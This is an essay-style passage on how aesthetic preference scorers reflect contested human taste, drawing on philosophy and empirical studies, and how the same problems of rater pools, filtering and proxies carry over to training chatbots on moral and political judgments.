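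In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin, Phelan and colleagues tested whether exposure has the same effect when the paintings are bad. They used 48 landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, a commercially successful American painter whom they and many critics considered bad, and 12 by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. One group of students saw the paintings during classes over seven weeks, some once and others several times. A control group saw them only when rating them. The table shows average liking on a scale from 1 to 10.

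| Painter | Control group | Students who saw the paintings repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Kinkade | 5.80 | 4.92 |
| Millais | 5.22 | 5.67 |

The fall for Kinkade was significant, but the rise for Millais was not. In the blog post *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) propose a rough test based on this result: a painting is probably bad if people like it less after seeing it repeatedly.

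The experiment is too weak to support that test. The effect of exposure did not differ significantly between the two painters, and the students saw four times as many Kinkades as Millaises, so they may have tired of the Kinkades. Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran (2019), in *Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli*, suggest instead that exposure lowers liking for anything unpleasant. That explanation fits less well, because the control group liked the Kinkades more than the Millaises.

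The choice of paintings is also a problem. When selecting bad art for a follow-up, the team dropped paintings by Armen Eloyan because its members had grown to like them. If researchers exclude paintings that improve with exposure, they can't use the remaining ones to show that bad art gets worse with exposure.

Still, the idea is easy to test on scorers. A developer could have people rate a few hundred generated pictures at first sight and again after seeing them on ten different days, then train one scorer on each set of ratings. If the second scorer gave glossy portraits lower scores and grainy photographs higher scores than the first did, that would suggest that current scorers measure first impressions. Including equal numbers of each style would reduce the problem with the Kinkades.

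### How much taste people share

Hume believed that the principles of taste were nearly the same in everyone. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) found that how much people agree depends heavily on what they are looking at. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) gives the levels of agreement between participants.

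| Subject | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Faces | 66% |
| Natural landscapes | 29% |
| Architecture | 12% |
| Artworks | 8% |

People were about equally consistent with their own earlier answers in every category, so carelessness can't explain the low agreement on art. Vessel and colleagues suggest that people value similar features in faces and landscapes because these matter more in everyday decisions.

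Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, separated lasting personal preferences from random variation by having 95 women in Vienna rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. They then calculated

private share = personal variance / (personal variance + shared variance)

Personal variance comes from differences in which pictures each woman liked, and shared variance comes from differences between the pictures' average ratings. Personal variance made up 74 percent of the two combined for the paintings (1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460)) and 36 percent for the faces.

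About half of the women instead rated how much other people would like each picture. Their average guesses correlated with the other group's average liking at 0.98 for the faces but only 0.64 for the paintings. A candidate who guessed what others like could therefore do very well on an entrance test made up of faces. The lower correlation for paintings suggests that raters can't reliably report the public's taste in abstract art, even if they are asked to.

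None of the women were art experts, so Hume could say that they disagreed because they lacked practice. If he is right, agreement should rise with training. But it would also rise if art schools taught everyone the same preferences, so a rise would not show that he is right.

Differences in how much raters agree can also affect what a quality filter keeps. Suppose that ratings of landscapes and artworks both average 5, with a standard deviation of 2, and that shared taste accounts for 29 percent of the variance for landscapes and 8 percent for artworks. If many people rate each image, the average scores per image have a standard deviation of about 1.08 for landscapes and 0.57 for artworks. If these scores follow bell curves, a cut-off of 7 keeps about 3 percent of the landscapes but only one artwork in 5,000, even though the two categories have the same average rating.

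This may be another reason landscapes and portraits dominate the LAION predictor's highest scores. If so, they should also be over-represented among the lowest scores, which researchers could check with existing data.

### Kant and the hundred voices

In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant distinguishes the agreeable from the beautiful. Someone who calls a wine agreeable means only that they like it, while someone who calls a building beautiful claims that everyone ought to agree, even though the judgment rests on a feeling. Kant thinks this claim makes sense only if the pleasure is disinterested, meaning it doesn't depend on wanting or using the object. If nothing personal causes the pleasure, a person can expect others to share it.

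Kant also denies that rules or votes can prove such a judgment. A hundred people praising a poem can't make someone who is unmoved by it find it beautiful. The grainy photograph's score is a prediction of other people's judgments, so it can be a reason to look at the photograph but can't replace looking at it. Many of the ratings behind the score would also concern the agreeable, as when a rater picks a portrait because the person in it is attractive.

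Goree, Khoo and Crandall, in *Correct for Whom?* (2023), argue that research on aesthetic scoring has treated the average rating as Kant's disinterested judgment and personal interests as noise. If that were right, they reason, average scores should predict everyone's choices about equally well. They had 165 people in the US each compare 100 pairs of photographs from AADB, a dataset with published average ratings. Participants could choose a photograph or say they enjoyed both, enjoyed neither or found the two too different.

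The published averages predicted 42.7 percent of the answers overall, but between 28.75 and 57.5 percent for individual participants. Goree and colleagues conclude that the averages represent some people's tastes significantly better than others'. However, each person's figure seems to be based on only 80 pairs. Even if the averages predicted everyone's answers equally well, 165 such figures would range from about 28 to 57 percent by chance, so the observed range is poor evidence against the Kantian view.

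Their test of a personal scorer provides better evidence. Fitting the scorer to 20 of each person's answers left its average accuracy about the same, but the standard deviation of accuracy between people rose from 6.5 to 12.9 percentage points. Chance would account for only about 5.5 points. The fitting apparently made the scorer more accurate for some people and less accurate for others, though the scorer dates from 2017.

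A more basic difficulty for Kant is that people can't reliably tell whether their own pleasure is disinterested. Someone may believe they admire a portrait's composition when they are responding to the sitter's face.

### Class, education and exclusion

Goree and colleagues point out that Kant also thought women had a natural affinity for the beautiful and men for the sublime. They quote the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer, who argues that standards of taste absorb the prevailing social values however hard people try to remove bias. In her account, the preferences of people who already had cultural standing became the standards for everyone else.

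The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu made a related argument in *Distinction* (1979), using surveys from the 1960s. Respondents judged which subjects would make a beautiful photograph. Most accepted a sunset, while those with more education were more likely to accept cabbages or the bark of a tree. Bourdieu argued that people learn to admire form in ordinary subjects through schooling and freedom from material worries, and that this kind of taste serves as a sign of status.

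On this view, the photograph's 6.5 is evidence of who the raters were and where they learned to look at photographs. But the view doesn't imply that every scoring model reproduces elite taste. The LAION predictor scores landscapes highly and gives none of its highest scores to abstract paintings. That is closer to the popular taste in Bourdieu's surveys than to the taste of a modern art museum.

A study of twins, *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, supports part of Bourdieu's account. Environment, including the environment that twins shared, seemed to explain all the variation in how typical people's taste in abstract images was, though families share much besides class. In Goree and colleagues' data, neither education nor any other demographic trait significantly predicted whether someone's choices matched the published averages, but most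 participants came through one university's mailing list.

Where a standard came from doesn't determine whether it is good. Even if wealthy people were the first to distinguish good violins from bad ones, their judgments could still be right. The complaint that museums wrongly ignored good paintings by women assumes that the paintings were good. Someone who thinks standards reflect only power can object that the exclusion was unfair, but not that the museums missed something of value. Korsmeyer's claim avoids this problem, because social values can influence a standard without being the only thing it reflects.

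### Relativism and faultless disagreement

Suppose Ana thinks heavy grain improves a photograph and Ben thinks it doesn't. In 2004 the philosopher Max Kölbel defined a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes a claim, another believes its opposite, and neither has made a mistake. Relativists say this is possible because the truth of a claim like Ana's depends on a standard of taste, so "the grain improves it" can be true by her standard and false by Ben's.

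John MacFarlane's version uses the standard of whoever assesses the claim. If Ana comes to dislike grain, she should withdraw her earlier claim as false, even though it was true by the taste she had when she made it.

For a relativist, a score without a named rater pool is incomplete, like a clock time without a time zone. The photograph might be a 6.5 for DPChallenge members and a 4 for wedding photographers, with no fact about which score is correct. A personal scorer would estimate how good the picture is by one user's standard, which may be all that user wants to know.

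But relativism has trouble explaining how taste can improve. Suppose Ana studies photography for ten years and comes to admire pictures she once found dull. Then she spends a year looking only at glossy portraits and finds those pictures dull again. Each change seems like an improvement by the taste she has after it. Most people would say that she learned something the first time and may have lost something the second time. To agree, a relativist needs a reason to prefer one standard to another, and Hume's five qualities are an obvious candidate.

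### Expressivism

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer argued that words like "beautiful" don't describe anything. On his view, someone who calls a photograph beautiful expresses a feeling and invites others to share it, which is no more true or false than applause. Saying "I like this photograph" is different because it reports a feeling, and the report can be false.

If Ayer is right, a scorer predicts people's approval, and there is no further quality for it to measure. It can still make errors, for instance by predicting that people will like a waxy face that they actually dislike. A developer who says that a generator's pictures are better because they score higher is reporting a prediction of other people's approval and expressing their own.

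The standard objection to Ayer's theory, due to Peter Geach, concerns sentences that use "good" without expressing approval. "If the photograph is good, the gallery should buy it" expresses no admiration for the photograph. Yet anyone who accepts that sentence and also accepts that the photograph is good should conclude that the gallery should buy it. This argument works only if "good" means the same thing in both premises. Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn have proposed answers, but these require a more complicated theory than Ayer's.

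People also say things like "I love this film, but it isn't any good." An expressivist can explain this as two attitudes: the speaker enjoys the film and disapproves of admiring it. Preference data usually record only one of them, and the wording of the question partly determines which one, as the face rankings collected by Mannering and colleagues suggest.

### Value capture

Even a scorer that measures something real can change what its users care about. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it value capture when people with rich values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, often a number, and come to pursue the simplified version instead. For example, someone might start walking for health and pleasure, buy a step counter, and end up pacing the hallway at night to reach a target.

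A single score for beauty doesn't show why people enjoy a work. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* describes how listeners can enjoy a piece of music for its tempo, its harmony, the musician's skill or the sadness it evokes. Two pieces with the same score may therefore share no quality that anyone values.

Developers are most exposed to value capture, because they see the scores every day and compete on leaderboards. Most users see only the pictures, so any effect on their taste would probably come through exposure, as in Cutting's class. The reversed alignment that Guo and colleagues predict could also happen this way. Goree and colleagues have a related concern, that choices about how to collect ratings could legitimise some differences in taste and not others. They call this the "computational construction of taste".

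A warning about value capture can also obscure the benefits of simple measures. Simple measures let large teams work towards the same goal, and they can help correct people who overrate their own judgment. Without any measure, a developer may just follow the taste of the most senior person in the room. There is also little direct evidence that aesthetic scores have captured anyone's values. A study could look for it by having designers rank a set of pictures before and after a year of working with a scorer, then checking whether their rankings moved towards its scores more than the rankings of designers who didn't use one.

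### Whether AI should share human taste

All of this assumes that a scorer should follow some kind of human taste. In *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, Helliwell (2024) argues that the problem of aligning AI with human values, as researchers usually describe it, covers aesthetic values as well as moral ones, but that full alignment with aesthetic values would be undesirable. She presents this as support for the philosopher Martin Peterson's moderate thesis that AI should align with some human values but not all.

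In an interview for the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *The Art of Misalignment*, Helliwell says that people will sometimes want an AI that doesn't fully match their aesthetic values. She thinks alignment matters more when a creative product has ethical consequences. She notes that misalignment in today's image generators is a limited problem, since users who dislike the results can stop using them. The programme introduces her idea as the possibility that AI could create aesthetic value by challenging human taste.

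The early rejection of Impressionism gives this some plausibility. But most pictures that people dislike are not ahead of their time. A generator that produces only static is badly misaligned with human taste, and that gives it no artistic value. Someone has to judge the pictures to tell a worthwhile challenge from a failure. If nobody ever comes to value them, it is hard to see what their aesthetic value would consist of.

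Helliwell's conclusion is therefore more convincing as a reason not to match people's current average taste than as a reason to ignore human taste altogether. A developer could act on it by keeping some low-scoring pictures, showing them to practised viewers several times over a few months, and training on the ones those viewers come to admire.

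## What carries over to moral and political judgments

The problems of aesthetic scorers could recur when developers train chatbots on people's judgments of whether an answer is helpful, fair or harmless. The score may depend on who the raters were, a filter may drop the contested cases, the scorer may learn a stand-in for quality, and training may make nearly all of the output follow a preference that only a small majority of raters hold.

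### Who calls a conversation unsafe

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. In the more detailed of its two datasets, 123 US raters each judged the same 350 conversations, and the researchers dropped 19 of them afterward for careless work. Raters answered 16 safety questions covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A conversation counted as unsafe for a rater who answered "yes" to any of these questions.

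*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings of a conversation in which the user says "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. 61 raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Seventy percent of Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of White raters.

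Most labelling projects collect only three to five ratings per item. Suppose a developer asks five people to rate the conversation and labels it unsafe if at least three say it is. A panel drawn from the whole pool would label it unsafe about 66 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for panels that rate as the Black raters did and 25 percent for panels that rate as the White raters did.

Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and it overstates how well a rater's race generally predicts their ratings. Across 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the US and India, race alone had no clear effect once their statistical model held other traits constant. Combinations of traits mattered more. South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were less likely to call one unsafe. But some groups were tiny, and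 adding such combinations only raised the share of variation explained by the model's predictors from 28 to 30 percent.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, studied preferences between whole models. They had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk with 21 language models and rate the answers. Participants chose their own topics, but the instructions steered some conversations towards values and controversy. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Counting only participants from Africa raised Mistral 7B seven places, and counting only US participants lowered Google's PaLM 2 four places. Some of this variation is noise, because even random samples of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings.

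The team then simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone. When all 100 were men, the US sample as a whole tended to like the chosen model less than when the 100 were representative. When all 100 were White, non-White participants did worse, but a developer who looked only at the average would have missed this because the sample as a whole seemed to do slightly better.

No single model suited most people. The most popular one was US participants' first choice only 45 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from choosing at random among four answers. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may differ less in quality, in which case people's choices would depend more on taste and values.

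### Filters for agreement

Safety data can also be filtered by agreement. Homan and colleagues used three warning signs to find careless raters: disagreeing with other raters unusually often, giving the same answer over and over, and working at an unusual speed. The team reviewed the flagged raters' answers by hand before removing anyone. This check matters because someone with a sincere but uncommon view of harm would also disagree with other raters unusually often.

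Developers can also filter the items. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* describes methods that favour pairs of answers where one is clearly preferred, because these give a stronger training signal. The methods aren't specific to moral questions, but suppose a developer applied the same idea to them and kept a conversation only if all five raters agreed on whether it was unsafe. The lynching conversation would be kept about 8 percent of the time, and one that 95 percent of raters judge the same way would be kept 77 percent of the time. The scorer would learn mostly from easy cases and have to extrapolate to the hard ones.

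Another option is to trust experts. In-house trust and safety specialists labelled the same 350 DICES conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34 percent of cases. In 30 percent, the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe. The crowd may have missed harms that a trained person notices. But these experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying company policy while the crowd used its own judgment. Admitting only raters who agree with the experts, much as HPSv3 did with artists, would favour the experts without showing which explanation is right. Researchers could investigate that using the reasons the experts recorded for their labels.

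### Stand-ins for a good answer

Kirk and colleagues found that participants gave higher ratings to answers that were longer, used numbered lists or ended with a question. They gave lower ratings to refusals and, to a lesser extent, to answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." These features explained only 6 percent of the variation in ratings, so participants were mostly responding to something else. But training can magnify a small, consistent preference, and magnifying the one against refusals and disclaimers would make a chatbot less likely to decline to take sides, including on some political questions where declining may be the better answer.

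The overall safety label in DICES has the opposite problem. One of the dataset's questions covers political affiliations, which the instructions describe as including engagement with any controversial topic. A "yes" gives the whole conversation an unsafe label. A scorer trained on the overall label could learn to give a careful answer about gun control a low score because of its subject. Training on the two datasets could push a chatbot in opposite directions on the same question, though neither direction has much to do with whether the answer is fair. DICES keeps the answers to each question, so a developer can leave out the one about political affiliations.

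### Narrow answers to questions that divide people

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) tested whether alignment training narrows the opinions a model expresses. They asked models multiple-choice questions from international surveys, before and after the training, and compared the models' answers with people's. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distribution of a model's answers and that of people's answers, which is zero if the two are identical and grows as they diverge.

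| Model | US, before | US, after | Japan, before | Japan, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The distance between the answers of Americans and Japanese people was 0.26. After training, three of the four models were about twice as far from either country as the countries were from each other. The models' answers also became less varied.

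This is consistent with the formula under which a 55 percent preference can come to dominate a generator's output, but supervised fine-tuning may also have narrowed the answers. If amplifying majority preferences caused the narrowing, the extra probability should have gone to the answers most raters preferred. Testing this would require the raters' own choices on the same questions.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared variation among people with variation among models. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. For most prompts, two answers leaned towards opposite ends of a scale of values, one was balanced, and one was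 a language model's usual reply. The scale ran either from traditional and religious values to secular ones or from economic and physical security to self-expression.

Participants' choices varied widely on both scales in every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers fell on the secular, self-expressive side, which contained only 41 percent of the participants' scores.

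The comparison probably overstates how much people differ. If the prompts were split evenly between the scales, each participant saw about seven prompts per scale. If participants chose at random among the three prepared answers, their averages would fall around the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even people with identical values would therefore get somewhat different averages. Comparing each participant's scores on two halves of their prompts would show how much of the spread is stable.

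The models' uniformity also limits what raters can teach them. When the team had a model write four answers to a prompt independently, on average only 15 percent of the sets included an answer with traditional values. A rater who wanted such an answer usually had none to choose, just as HPSv3's raters seldom saw a deliberately murky photograph. Asking a model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60 percent.

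To test the effect on training, the team tried to teach models each set of values using different collections of answers, with a language model in place of the raters. With independently written answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals little more often than chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. They won roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time when trained with the deliberately varied answers. Recruiting more diverse raters therefore isn't enough if they all choose from the same narrow set of answers.

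### Where the comparison with taste breaks down

A personal scorer is often a fair way to handle disagreement about pictures, because giving one user a picture he likes does not harm other people the way bad moral advice can. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot whether he may turn away tenants of a certain ethnic group, and his past ratings suggest that he would like to hear "yes". A personal scorer could predict his approval perfectly, but a "yes" would harm the tenants, who never rated anything.

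People also expect others to abide by their moral judgments. Someone who says that beating a child is wrong usually means that other parents must not do it either. Kant thought that someone who calls a building beautiful demands everyone's agreement too, but few people think this entitles them to stop a neighbour from admiring an ugly one. People base laws, punishment and blame on moral claims.

Some questions need one answer for everybody. A hospital with one kidney can't allocate it by each patient's own idea of fairness, and a website must either remove a post or leave it up. Someone then has to combine people's judgments, and the result can depend on the method, as it did with the Borda count.

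Finally, some moral views are mistaken. A scorer trained on slaveholders' ratings could have predicted their approval accurately and given high scores to defences of slavery. Adding ratings from more slaveholders would only have improved its predictions. The lynching conversation may be a smaller case of the same problem. If the raters who called it unsafe recognised a threat that others missed, they resemble the taster who detected iron in Hume's barrel, and counting every rating equally could give the wrong answer.

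A philosopher who thinks moral claims only express attitudes would object to the word "mistaken", but can still oppose building a chatbot that defends slavery to users who want it to.

Taste and ethics overlap. Pictures that sexualise women can affect people who never asked for them, and a film poster needs one design for everyone. Some moral questions, such as how strictly to keep a religious fast, mainly concern the person asking, so it seems reasonable to fit the answer to that person's values. A developer deciding whether to personalise should therefore ask who bears the consequences, whatever the topic. Kirk and colleagues point out that ratings can conflict with other people's interests or the rater's own, and they recommend being open about disagreements before combining the ratings.

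### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways for a model to represent disagreement. Suppose 70 percent of a country's people think assisted dying should be legal, 30 percent disagree, and a user asks the model about it.

- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society regards as acceptable.
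- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as that of a Catholic or a utilitarian.
- A distributionally pluralistic model matches the population, so it supports legalisation in 70 percent of its answers and opposes it in 30 percent.

The main difficulty with the Overton approach is deciding which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A popular falsehood could meet the second criterion, though they allow developers to add restrictions. They also warn of false balance and suggest stating how much support each position has.

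*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) proposes judging answers that present several positions by two numbers. Coverage is the share of people's positions that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's positions that people actually hold. If people hold five positions and an answer lists eight, including four of the five, its coverage is 80 percent and its validity is 50 percent. If answers were judged on coverage alone, a model could score well by listing every view imaginable.

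*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two recent benchmarks that measure coverage. OvertonBench relies on people's judgments of whether an answer represents their viewpoint, while PluralEval extracts opinions from real online discussions and uses a model to check which of them an answer expresses. The few studies of Overton pluralism that met the criteria for Wu and Bodhwani's literature review all used a general population, and none tested whether an answer covered the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

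Steerability raises the question of which perspectives to allow, and the landlord's case shows why users can't be free to choose any they like. Steerability also invites stereotypes, because people who share a label often disagree. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can respond strongly to a group's label without reflecting the group's views more accurately. Suppose 60 percent of a group supports a policy, and the model supports it 50 percent of the time by default. If naming the group raises the model's support to 90 percent, the model has moved in the right direction, but its error has grown from 10 points to 30.

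Even correct answers may not show that steering worked. In one of the domains that *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested, models reached similar accuracy even though they followed an organisation's decision process to very different degrees. Such models could give different answers on a new kind of case, where the organisation's reasons matter most.

Training a model to express each opinion as often as a population holds it is useful for simulating a survey, but the model would give odd advice. If three in ten people think assisted dying should be illegal, it would tell about three users in ten that it should be, without telling them that most others heard the opposite. It would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and a developer with users around the world would have to decide which population to match.

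A match on the overall rate can also hide large errors. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size support a policy at rates of 80 and 20 percent. A model that swaps the two rates is wrong by 60 points on each group but still matches the overall rate of 50 percent.

### Answers that both sides approve of

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a standard close to Overton pluralism on 20 divisive US issues. They first excluded any answer if another had higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. The most neutral of the remaining answers is the one with the most nearly equal approval from the two sides.

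The team took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and collected eight answers to each. Five were the usual answers of five models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, which were one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a paragraph from each side. The 7,434 participants stated their own positions and rated four answers each, without knowing which model had written them. The table shows average approval, where 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing with "I approve of this AI response" and 0.75 means agreeing.

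| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, written for conservatives | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, written for liberals | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On average, each side's approval was less than 10 points lower for the balanced answer than for an answer written for that side. This is encouraging, although 0.68 is still short of "agree".

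The table also shows how the makeup of a rater pool could bias a reward model. If equal numbers from each side rated these answers, the balanced answer would have the highest average, at about 0.69. If 90 percent of the raters were liberal, the answer written for liberals would have the highest, at 0.72. Comparing approval group by group prevents this, but only if the developer has recorded each rater's position.

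On some issues, people approved of a balanced answer much less than one that took their side. The gap was 26 points for conservatives on abortion and 14 points for liberals on shifting police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these gaps to people disapproving of any mention of the other side. One participant wrote that there were no two sides to consider on school vouchers.

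That participant may be wrong about vouchers, but the objection is sometimes right. In 1850, a balanced answer about slavery might have won equal approval from slaveholders and abolitionists, especially if nobody had surveyed the people who were enslaved. Equal approval shows that both groups accept an answer as fair, which can help keep their trust, but not that both groups' views deserve a paragraph. Stray and colleagues limited the study to disputes about values, so it doesn't test what a model should do when one side rejects well-established facts.

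### Written guidance and learned scores

AI companies have their own tests of political neutrality. According to Stray and colleagues, these tests are proprietary and cover only a US liberal–conservative divide, and the companies don't check the results with human raters. The tests also lack rigorous definitions of words such as "balance" and "bias".

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish written guidance for their models, and both documents come closest to the Overton approach. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, but it should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should likewise describe significant viewpoints fairly.

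Written guidance can include reasons that people can read and dispute, while a reward model's score shows only that one answer ranks above another. On abortion, for example, training on users' approval would push a model to leave out the opposing side for conservatives and liberals alike. Written guidance can include a rule to accept lower ratings for covering both sides, along with the reason for it.

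Training with written principles still relies on learned judgments. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* describes Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a language model criticises and revises answers according to written principles and produces preference labels. The chatbot therefore learns that model's interpretation of the principles. The survey also reports that language models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers, answers they see first and answers from their own model family.

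People don't apply their own principles consistently either. Kirk and colleagues asked participants, before their conversations with chatbots, to rate how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them. These ratings correlated only weakly with the qualities participants later gave as reasons for choosing an answer, though the design of the task may partly explain this. A developer could therefore get two different chatbots from the same people, depending on whether it trained on their stated principles or their choices. It isn't obvious which better reflects their values, because people state principles without considering a specific case, and an answer's length can influence their choices.

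Asking raters for reasons along with their choices would help. In the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released with their survey, annotators explained 44 percent of their 233,319 comparisons in their own words. Such explanations can show whether a rater preferred an answer because they agreed with it or because they thought it was fair to people they disagree with, which a click alone can't show.
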